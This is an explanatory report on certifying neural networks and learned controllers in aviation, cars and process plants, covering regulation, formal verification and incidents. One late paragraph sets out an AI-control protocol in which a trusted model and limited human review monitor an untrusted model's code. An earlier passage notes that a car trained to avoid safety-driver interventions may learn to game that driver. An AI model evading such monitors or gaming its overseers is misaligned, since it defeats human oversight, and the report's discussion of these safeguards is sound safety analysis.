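EASA asks for explanations for two groups of people. Engineers and certifiers need to find out why the network went wrong in a test. Pilots and air traffic controllers need information they can use as they work. For the runway display, a heatmap could show engineers which parts of an image influenced the result most. A pilot on final approach could use a warning that the network is unsure, but not a heatmap.

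A heatmap explains less than the shadow prices of an MPC system. An engineer may learn from a heatmap that the runway's edges influenced the network's output, but not whether the network would recognise the same runway in rain. Some heatmaps may not reflect what the network learned. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues replaced trained weights with random ones and found that some heatmap methods still produced much the same picture. EASA accepts that full insight may be impossible and expects additional safety measures when it is.

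Once the network is in service, the company records data to check whether its use remains safe, to update the safety assessment and to help investigators after an accident. A runtime monitor could also warn the pilot when the aircraft leaves the operating domain, for example when visibility falls below 5 kilometres. The network does not learn from the recorded data in flight, and if the company retrains it, the new version needs its own evidence.

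For now, EASA accepts only networks trained on labelled examples before use. It also excludes components at levels A and B, the two strictest. These limits apply even when the network is a small part of a larger system, because the network must meet the full requirements of its assigned level.

### A common aviation standard and the FAA's approach

SAE International and EUROCAE are jointly writing a standard, ARP6983/ED-324, that has similar limits. Its first issue covers only non-adaptive networks trained with labelled examples, up to level C, according to the committee slides *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). The standard adds a layer between the existing standards for aircraft systems and those for software and hardware. Engineers use this layer to specify, train and verify the network, then program the result under DO-178C like any other software.

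SAE's first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and the schedule has slipped. The slides gave a publication target of June 2026, and EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gave the third quarter. In late October, the committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December.

The FAA chose to start from individual projects. In its 2024 roadmap, it tells applicants to use existing certification processes unless these are clearly inadequate, and to begin with less critical functions. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in use, and will at first approve only learned AI. It also warns against personifying AI, because the designers and developers remain accountable.

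In meetings with industry, the FAA has described what it wants to know about a trained network. Bezzecchi and colleagues list six characteristics:

- how closely its outputs match the expected ones in the data
- how it behaves inside and outside its operating domain
- its expected error on new inputs
- the statistical confidence in its outputs
- how much an output changes when an input changes slightly
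- whether the data cover all valid inputs

An applicant would turn these into requirements for its own system. For the tank network, one requirement might be that a 1-millimetre change in the measured level never changes the command by more than 1 millimetre. An engineer could prove this for a small network or test it on the finished product, without knowing how the network was trained.

### What the EU AI Act adds

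The EU's AI Act of 2024 is binding law, but it affects machines, cars and aircraft differently. It classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that is on the Act's list and needs an outside assessment before sale. A safety component is one that performs a safety function, or whose failure would endanger people or property. The developer of a high-risk system must manage its risks, control the quality of its data, keep records, make human oversight possible, and achieve suitable accuracy and robustness.

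The 2024 text applies these duties directly to machinery. Cars and aircraft remain under their existing approval laws, but the Commission must take the same requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. A carmaker would therefore meet the requirements through type approval, and an aircraft maker through EASA.

EASA has begun this work with a proposal for detailed specifications (NPA 2025-07), which it links to Article 108 of the Act. EASA opened a public consultation on the proposal in November 2025 (AINonline, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, 2025). The proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or work with them (Ryan, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, 2026). The consultation closed in March 2026, and in September EASA had not yet published its replies to the comments. A second proposal will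 apply the general requirements to particular parts of aviation.

The Act's duties for safety components in products were originally due to begin on 2 August 2027. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move the start to 2 August 2028. They also agreed to treat machinery more like cars and aircraft, applying the AI requirements through the EU's Machinery Regulation.

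That regulation applies from 20 January 2027. It requires an outside assessment of safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". The wording clearly covers a component that keeps learning in use. It is less clear whether it covers a network with fixed weights, the kind developers are most likely to propose.

An ordinary MPC solver probably falls outside the AI Act, because Commission guidelines from February 2025 exclude established methods of mathematical optimisation. A company that replaced the solver with a neural network could therefore take on new legal duties even if the controller's commands barely changed.

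| Document | Legal force |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Machinery Regulation | Binding law, from the dates they set |
| NPA 2025-07 | None until the EU adopts it |
| EASA concept papers | Guidance, but EASA can write their objectives into the conditions for a particular project |
| FAA roadmap | A statement of strategy. The FAA settles the details with each applicant |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Voluntary. Authorities would have to recognise it as a means of compliance |
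| ISO/PAS 8800, TR 5469 and TS 22440 | Voluntary, though a court could treat ISO/PAS 8800 as evidence of good practice |

### What authorities and assessors have accepted

The best-documented case in aviation is a small function from Collins Aerospace that suggests a cruising altitude to the pilot. Collins replaced the function's slow algorithm with a compact neural network. The function is rated level D, meaning a failure has only minor effects, and the pilot decides whether to follow the advice.

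Collins gave the FAA a description of the network, its operating domain, its training data and its test results. They then agreed on what evidence would show that the network meets the airworthiness rules, and the FAA recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper, the document it uses to settle unusual certification questions. The agreement covers how to show compliance for this function and applies to several of the FAA's equipment standards, but it isn't a general approval of neural networks.

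Bezzecchi and colleagues present the project as proof that existing processes can be used to certify machine learning. Cofer works for Collins, so this is partly a developer's view of its own success. The function was also unusually easy to check, because the network replaced an algorithm and Collins could presumably compare the two on as many inputs as it liked. A network that recognizes runways in images can't be checked this way, because no known algorithm gives the right answer for every image.

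Daedalean has worked on that harder problem with both the FAA and EASA. In 2022 the FAA published a 140-page report on its joint research with Daedalean into runway guidance by neural network. Daedalean's own timeline lists certification of a specific application as the next step after the two authorities issue project papers.

*EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year* (Dubois, 2024) reported that EASA had a framework ready and expected to certify its first level 1 AI system in 2025. Bezzecchi and colleagues also expected formal approvals by the end of that year. Public confirmation of any such approval is hard to find. At a conference in September 2026, EASA showed ten AI systems chosen from 50 entries, including a cockpit assistant that helps crews compare options. Attendees voted for the winners, so winning a medal is not evidence that a system is safe.

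Assessments in the car industry often concern something other than the neural network. In 2020 TÜV SÜD found that Nvidia's Xavier chip, which runs neural networks in cars, met the ISO 26262 requirements for random hardware faults at ASIL C and for systematic faults at ASIL D. A carmaker can use this as evidence that the chip will calculate a network's output correctly, but the output may still be wrong if the network was badly trained.

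Authorities have also approved whole cars that rely on learned components. In December 2021 Germany's motor transport authority, the KBA, approved Drive Pilot, a Mercedes-Benz system that drives by itself in motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h. Such systems commonly use neural networks to interpret camera images. Under UN Regulation 157, the authority examines the manufacturer's safety documentation and processes, and tests the car on a track and on the road. The approval therefore covers the complete car, including its other sensors and its handover to the driver, within narrow limits, and does not establish how often the network alone misses an object.

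As with emissions approval, officials can test results without following the controller's calculations. But an emissions test cycle represents normal driving fairly well, whereas a few days of test drives include hardly any of the rare events in which a car might kill someone.

### Objections to the new rules

The FAA's main complaint about ARP6983/ED-324 is that it concentrates on the development process instead of evaluating the finished network. A company could document its data and training perfectly and still produce a network that fails in fog. The committee replies in its slides that performance requirements come from the level of the whole system, and that a network is qualified if it is correct and not otherwise. The objection still has some force, since a good process is valuable mainly because it makes a good network more likely. But testing the network alone isn't enough, because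 nobody can judge a test without knowing where its data came from.

The slides go further and describe safety in machine learning as synonymous with performance at thresholds. An average can hide a dangerous weakness. If one pedestrian in 1,000 uses a wheelchair, a network that misses every wheelchair user and nobody else still detects 99.9% of pedestrians. The remedy is to set and test separate requirements for such groups, though this works only for groups that somebody has thought of. If the network detected the wheelchair user in each of 300 independent images, a developer could claim with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1% of wheelchair users in similar conditions.

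Manufacturers worry more about cost. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for two helicopter makers and Collins, warn that companies may have to certify the same network twice, once under European methods and once under American ones, which could make some applications uneconomic. They want both authorities to accept ED-324 as the common standard, run joint pilot projects and recognise each other's findings under an existing safety agreement. EASA supports a common standard in principle but was concerned that ED-324 would come too late for its own rulemaking. It also insists that the standard cover air traffic management as well as aircraft.

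The limit at level C can also be criticized for keeping learned components out of the functions where better performance could save the most lives. The committee defends the limit as a guard against the uncertainties of new technology. Authorities expect even the major failures that define level C to occur less than about once in 100,000 flight hours on an airliner. At 72 wrong images an hour, the runway network would make 7.2 million errors in that time, and the rest of the system would have to make nearly all of them harmless.

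The restriction to labelled examples matters most for controllers, because many learned controllers come from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out commands and adjusts itself to earn a higher score. The first issue of ARP6983/ED-324 leaves this method out. EUROCAE plans to publish an analysis by June 2027 of what the standard would need to cover it. A network trained to imitate an MPC controller would fit the first issue's limits on training, because it learns from labelled examples before use.

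## Trying the same steps on learned controllers

Google and the Japanese chemical company JSR began using learned controllers years before ISO published its first guidance on AI and functional safety, and neither needed an authority's approval. Both started, much as refineries had with MPC, on systems where a bad command would mainly waste energy and existing controls could take over.

### Starting above a trusted controller

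In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a program that recommended settings for the cooling equipment in Google's data centres, and operators applied the settings by hand. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the operators learned some new practices from the program, such as spreading the load over more machines, but found the manual work too laborious. Google then let the program control the cooling directly.

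Every five minutes, Google's program uses neural networks to predict how different combinations of settings would affect a data centre's energy use and temperatures. It discards combinations with uncertain predictions, then chooses the one with the lowest predicted energy use within the operators' limits. A separate control system in the data centre checks that choice against its own limits. If an operator switches the program off, the older rule-based controls take over. Google also confined the program to a narrow operating range, which reduced the energy savings.

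At launch the cooling was 12% more efficient than before, and nine months later about 30%. Because this is a before-and-after comparison, other changes in the data centres may explain part of the gain.

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a more careful experiment. For three months, a similar program and a rule-based controller from the equipment maker Trane alternated days running each of two cooling plants. The researchers discarded data from the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar weather and cooling demand. The program used 9% less energy than Trane's controller on a university campus and 13% less in a building with shops, flats and a clinic. It broke limits on measured quantities, such as temperatures, about as often as Trane's controller did.

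The program used 50 measurements to choose 12 settings. It drew 100,000 combinations that respected 59 limits on the settings themselves, then predicted each combination's energy use and 24 other quantities that had limits. It used the spread among several networks' predictions as a measure of uncertainty. If the chilled water must stay below 7 °C, for example, a combination with a prediction of 6.6 °C and a spread of 0.3 °C passes because the sum is 6.9 °C, while one with a prediction of 6.5 °C and a spread of 0.7 °C fails because the sum is 7.2 °C. When no safe combination remained, control returned to Trane's rules, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026).

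At JSR, the learned controller moved valves itself instead of sending targets to simpler controllers. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* describes the task. In a tower that purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. PID loops and advanced control had not solved this problem. Yokogawa, which makes plant control systems, trained a controller by reinforcement learning and introduced it in stages:

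1. The program learned on a simulator of the plant.
2. Engineers compared its choices with past operating data, including periods when something had gone wrong, and then with live data.
3. For six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and entered the ones they accepted.
4. The program controlled the valves directly, within rule-based limits, while the plant's alarms and interlocks stayed active. Operators could switch it off at any time.

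Refinery engineers had commissioned MPC in nearly the same order.

The direct trial ran for 35 days in January and February 2022. Yokogawa (2022) reports that the product met its specification throughout and that the task needed only monitoring. ENEOS Materials, which took over the business from JSR, formally adopted the controller in March 2023. Yokogawa (2023) reports that by then the controller had coped with outdoor temperatures that varied by about 40 °C over the year, and that it used 40% less steam than manual control. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS, said in 2026 that it had run for more than four years without problems caused by the model.

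These figures come from the vendor and its customer, and Yokogawa supported the Control Global article. The steam saving is relative to manual control, so it doesn't show that the program would beat a new MPC system designed for the same tower. The service record is also short by the standards of safety engineering. With 95% confidence, 840 hours without a failure show only that failures occur less than once every 280 hours or so, on average, and four years without a failure raise that figure to about 12,000. ENEOS could accept this because, as Sakura put it, the AI was "never the only safety barrier".

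Yokogawa has since used learned controllers on a more central part of a plant. *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (Gas Processing News, 2025) reports that several now run the unit that removes acid gases at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The companies introduced them in three phases and kept the plant's existing safety functions. Early results showed that the unit used 10 to 15% less steam and amine, the chemical that absorbs the gases, and about 5% less electricity. Aramco and Yokogawa were still evaluating the system in detail.

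### Proving limits on a finished network

A small network can be as open to analysis as a table of control laws. Most of the networks that engineers try to verify consist of units called ReLUs, which pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Two of them are enough to reproduce the tank controller exactly, where r stands for a ReLU:

u = 1 − r(1 + x/2) + r(x/2 − 1)

At x = 3 this gives 1 − 2.5 + 0.5 = −1, the correct command. Training rarely produces such neat numbers. Suppose it produces 0.52x in place of x/2. Each ReLU is either on or off, which divides the possible levels into three ranges, and the network's output is a straight line within each. The correct law is also made of straight lines, so the largest error must occur where one of the lines ends. An engineer can therefore bound the error at every level by checking only ±1.92, ±2 and the ends of the tank's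 range. The largest error is just under 0.04, at ±1.92.

The best-known application is ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. An early version looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about running it on certified aircraft computers. Researchers trained 45 neural networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft. Engineers had tested an earlier design in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but such tests can't rule out a wrong turn in an encounter that nobody simulated.

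In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues therefore tried to prove ten properties of the networks. With 300 ReLUs there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off, far too many to examine. Their program avoided most of them by calculating the range of values that could enter each ReLU. If the value can only lie between 2 and 5 in the encounters under study, for example, that ReLU is always on. After the program had tried both on and off for about a tenth of the ReLUs, the ranges often determined the state of all the others.

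One property requires a strong right turn if the other aircraft is near and approaches from the left. The proof for the relevant network took about five hours. Another proof took 50 hours, and for one property the program ran out of time. An eighth property was false because the network contradicted the table in at least one encounter, and the researchers planned to retrain the network.

Thirty-five networks failed another property, which required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-ranked advice when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Katz and colleagues report that these failures later proved acceptable, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice. That may be right, but an assessor would want the reason in writing before the test, since otherwise a developer could excuse any failure afterwards.

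Verification has since become much faster. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three programs settled all 186 standard checks on the ACAS Xu networks within a limit of 116 seconds each. They proved 139 and found counterexamples to 47. Other networks in the competition were larger or had other tasks:

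| Networks | Inputs | Parameters | What the programs checked | Settled by the best program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 13,000 | Rules about the advice, over whole regions of encounters | 186 of 186 |
| Drone controller | 6 | 275 | Stability within a region | 80 of 80 |
| Copies of a power-grid optimiser | 22 to 402 | 4,000 to 680,000 | How far an answer can break the grid's limits, for demand near a known case | 68 of 69 |
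| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 3,072 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Same label after tiny changes to a chosen image | 160 of 200 |

The image checks are much weaker than those for ACAS Xu, although the networks are larger. They show that a network gives one photograph the same label even if every pixel changes slightly. They don't cover a different photograph of the same object, because nobody can write down the set of all images that show a pedestrian. Newer designs are hard to verify at a useful size. For vision transformers, a common type of image network, the competition used versions with about 70,000 parameters that classified only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

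The verification programs make mistakes too. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none, although its developers call it "vibe-coded", which means AI wrote much of it. The organisers hope to eventually require proofs that a separate program can check, so that nobody has to trust the verifier.

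Even a correct proof may not cover the installed program. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) showed that the order and precision of a computer's arithmetic can change a network's output in ways that current verifiers miss. They also built networks that misbehave only on particular systems.

Good advice at each moment also doesn't guarantee that two aircraft stay apart. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) combines network verification with a model of how aircraft move to prove safety over whole encounters. The proofs cover two simplified open-source systems, because parts of the real one were not public.

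The FAA was exploring the 45 networks in 2018, according to *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018), but the ACAS Xu standard that followed in 2020 still relied on tables. In 2021 Damour and colleagues, including Airbus engineers, proposed a hybrid that would use a network where a proof shows that its advice is safe compared with the table, and keep parts of the table elsewhere.

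### Copying a trusted controller

ACAS Xu was easier to judge than most learned components because its table supplied an answer for every encounter. An MPC system can also supply answers to judge a network against. Engineers solve the optimisation problem for many states on a desktop computer, train a network on the answers and install only the network, whose running time is easy to bound. Parisini and Zoppoli proposed this for nonlinear MPC in 1995. For linear MPC, Karg and Lucia showed in 2020 that a deep ReLU network can represent the control law exactly, often in far less memory than a table.

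A trained network usually only approximates the original controller, so the original has to tolerate some error. In 2018 Hertneck and colleagues designed an MPC controller that stays stable and within its limits as long as the error in each command is no more than a fixed amount. They then had to show that the network's error stays below that amount. For the tank, the error is below 0.04. Near the target the correct command halves the deviation, so each new deviation is at most half the old one plus 0.04. The level therefore settles within 0.08 centimetres of the target.

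For larger networks, Hertneck and colleagues simulated the system from random starting states and used statistics to bound the share of states from which the network would exceed its permitted error. A verification program can replace this sampling if the network is small enough. In 2020 some of the same researchers helped run an approximate MPC controller on a real robot arm.

The power-grid networks in the competition are copies of this kind. Each predicts the solution of an optimisation problem that sets generator output, and the verifier checks how far the predicted solution could go outside the limits on lines, generators and voltages. The drone controller's check has an unusual weakness because its developers made the proof easier by describing the drone's motion with another small neural network. The stability result therefore applies to that approximation of the drone.

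A network trained to copy an MPC controller also copies its mistakes. If the pump in the MPC model is twice as strong as the real one, every training example contains that error. A calibration engineer who changes one weight in the MPC objective has to retrain the network and repeat the proof, much as with explicit MPC. Copying therefore suits an MPC controller that is trusted and rarely changed but runs too slowly on the available computer.

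### Keeping the optimiser and learning only its model

Engineers can also keep the objective, limits and solver and train only the prediction model. This differs little from ordinary MPC, whose models usually come from plant data. The cooling programs are close to this design, because their networks make predictions and a search chooses among the permitted settings. For this reason, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* does not count Google's data-centre system as confirmed reinforcement learning.

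Kabzan and colleagues tested the idea on a full-size driverless race car in 2019. Their MPC system combined a simple physical model of the car with a learned correction that it updated while driving. The correction used only 300 stored data points and included an estimate of its uncertainty. The controller kept the car further from the edge of the track where the uncertainty was higher. Lap times fell by 10%. The car was alone on the track, so a mistake would have damaged the car but not endangered other traffic.

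A learned model can improve a controller's performance without the safety argument depending on it. In 2013, Aswani and colleagues described an MPC design that uses a learned model in the cost function and a fixed model, with a known range of error, to enforce the limits. Suppose the tank's outlet draws in air if the level falls more than 0.2 centimetres below the target. Engineers know that one unit of command moves the level by 0.5 to 1 centimetre, and the learned model estimates 0.5. The level is now 0.4 centimetres too high, and the cost function penalises only deviation from the target.

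| Design | Command | Next level if the pump moves 0.5 cm per unit | Next level if it moves 1 cm per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned model for everything | −0.8 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Learned model for the cost, known range for the limit | −0.6 | 0.1 | −0.2 |

The second design stays within the limit even when the learned model is wrong, but only if the known range contains the true value. It loses a little accuracy when the model is right.

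The data need as much care as the model. Trane's rules had kept many settings the same for months, so Luo and colleagues found that their networks often learned to predict energy use without using the settings. The average error looked good, but an optimiser can't choose between settings if its model predicts the same result for all of them. The researchers found the fault with small tests, such as moving the target temperature of the chilled water by half a degree and comparing the predicted change in energy use with what experts expected. They also preferred data from days when their own program had tried varied settings. Refinery engineers had solved this problem decades earlier by changing each input in deliberate steps before they fitted a model.

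### Flying and driving under a monitor

In December 2022, software trained by reinforcement learning began to fly the X-62A, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test control programs. By September 2023, the software was flying practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A, and the aircraft can disconnect a test program that exceeds set limits. According to DARPA, the US defence research agency that ran the project, the safety pilots never had to take over during the dogfights.

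The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights. That pace would be impossible if every change needed new evidence at the strictest aviation level. It supports the argument by Hobbs and colleagues that engineers can revise a main controller freely when something else protects the aircraft. But nobody had to intervene in the dogfights, so they provide little evidence of how well a rescue would have worked. The trials also had highly trained pilots watching for trouble, which a commercial service would not have.

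A safety driver can play the same role on the road. In 2018 Kendall and colleagues trained a car to follow a lane from camera images in a handful of attempts, scoring it by the distance it covered before the driver took control. This method trains a controller quickly, but it makes the driver a weaker check on safety. A car trained to avoid interventions may learn to do whatever that driver tolerates, including late corrections, so another person or program would have to judge whether the result is safe.

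### Missing requirements and changing data

All these cases depended on someone being able to write down what the controller must not do. This was difficult even for a chiller plant. Luo and colleagues found that a building manager could easily say whether a particular situation was acceptable, but found it hard to list every limit in advance. Some of the limits the researchers collected contradicted one another and left no permitted setting. Others were so tight that Trane's own rules broke them. The researchers could correct the list during the experiment because a mistake would only reduce comfort or waste some energy.

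A gap in the list can kill someone on a public road. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and with each change it discarded her earlier movements, which it needed to predict her path. Its designers had not planned for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The safety driver, who was supposed to be the fallback, was looking at a phone.

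A complete list would still not be enough if the world changes after training. In the cooling experiments, chillers lost capacity over months as scale and dirt built up, then recovered at once after cleaning. When technicians recalibrated a temperature sensor, its readings jumped. Luo and colleagues therefore retrained their networks every day.

That keeps a controller up to date but prevents it from building up the service record that a proven-in-use argument needs, since each day's version has run for at most a day. ENEOS instead kept one model in service, even after modifications to the plant. Its controller can build up a record, but only while the tower behaves much as it did before. The cooling program could do without such a record because the checks on its settings and the fallback did not depend on how well the latest networks had learned.

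### Shared errors and missing fallbacks

A refinery's MPC model belongs to one plant, so a mistake in it usually stays there, but a company with a thousand driverless cars typically runs the same networks in all of them. In December 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that was being towed at an odd angle, and minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same truck. The software had wrongly predicted how the truck would move, and Waymo recalled the software of 444 cars. Calculations of safety from hours in service assume that failures are independent, but the second car repeated the first one's error, and any other car in the fleet would probably have done the same.

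The fallback can also cause harm. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from the company Cruise. The taxi hit her too and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and began the usual safe manoeuvre of pulling over, which dragged her about 6 metres. Cruise then recalled the software in 950 cars. A chemical plant can return to manual valves within minutes and lose only some steam, but the right fallback for a car in traffic depends on what is around it, and often only the car's learned perception can supply that information.

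General-purpose AI models that act as agents, by writing code, browsing the web or sending messages, are harder to certify. Every step described so far began with a list of inputs, permitted commands and operating conditions, and nobody can write such a list for an agent with access to the internet. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes filling this gap with a mathematical model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that proves that the AI meets the specification. MPC has always had a model and a specification, written for one machine at a time, but how to write them for open-ended tasks remains unsolved. Monitoring is easier to carry over. In *AI Control* (2023), Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues had a weaker, trusted model check code from a stronger, untrusted one, and reserved a limited amount of human review for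 the most suspicious samples. This works when somebody can stop the code before it runs, but an agent's email or payment may be impossible to take back.

### Fitted models and unproved limits in MPC

A developer of learned controllers could reply that MPC has most of these weaknesses too. Its models are fitted to data and go out of date, nobody proves that its weights and limits are right, and plants ran it for almost two decades without a rigorous stability proof. On this view, if companies accepted MPC on such evidence, they have little reason to demand more of a neural network.

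This reply is convincing for a controller like the one at ENEOS. That controller has a narrow task, its results appear on ordinary plant instruments, and operators can take over. Engineers can judge it by those results, as they judged early MPC, and it would be odd to reject it only because its control law was learned.

The reply is much weaker for perception, because perception errors are harder to notice. If the tank's pump is weaker than modeled, the measured level differs from the predicted one, and engineers can tell from a growing difference that the model is out of date. A network that misses a pedestrian produces no such difference. The next image goes through the same network, which may well miss the pedestrian again, so the error can go unnoticed unless another sensor detects the person.

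Correcting a known mistake is also easier in MPC than in a neural network. If engineers learn that the tank overflows at 8 centimetres above its target level, they can add one limit and know which line of the problem has changed. They may have to retune the controller and repeat some tests. If a pedestrian detector misses wheelchair users, its developers have to collect new images and retrain the network, which can change any of its millions of weights. They then have to check that it still recognises everyone it recognised before.
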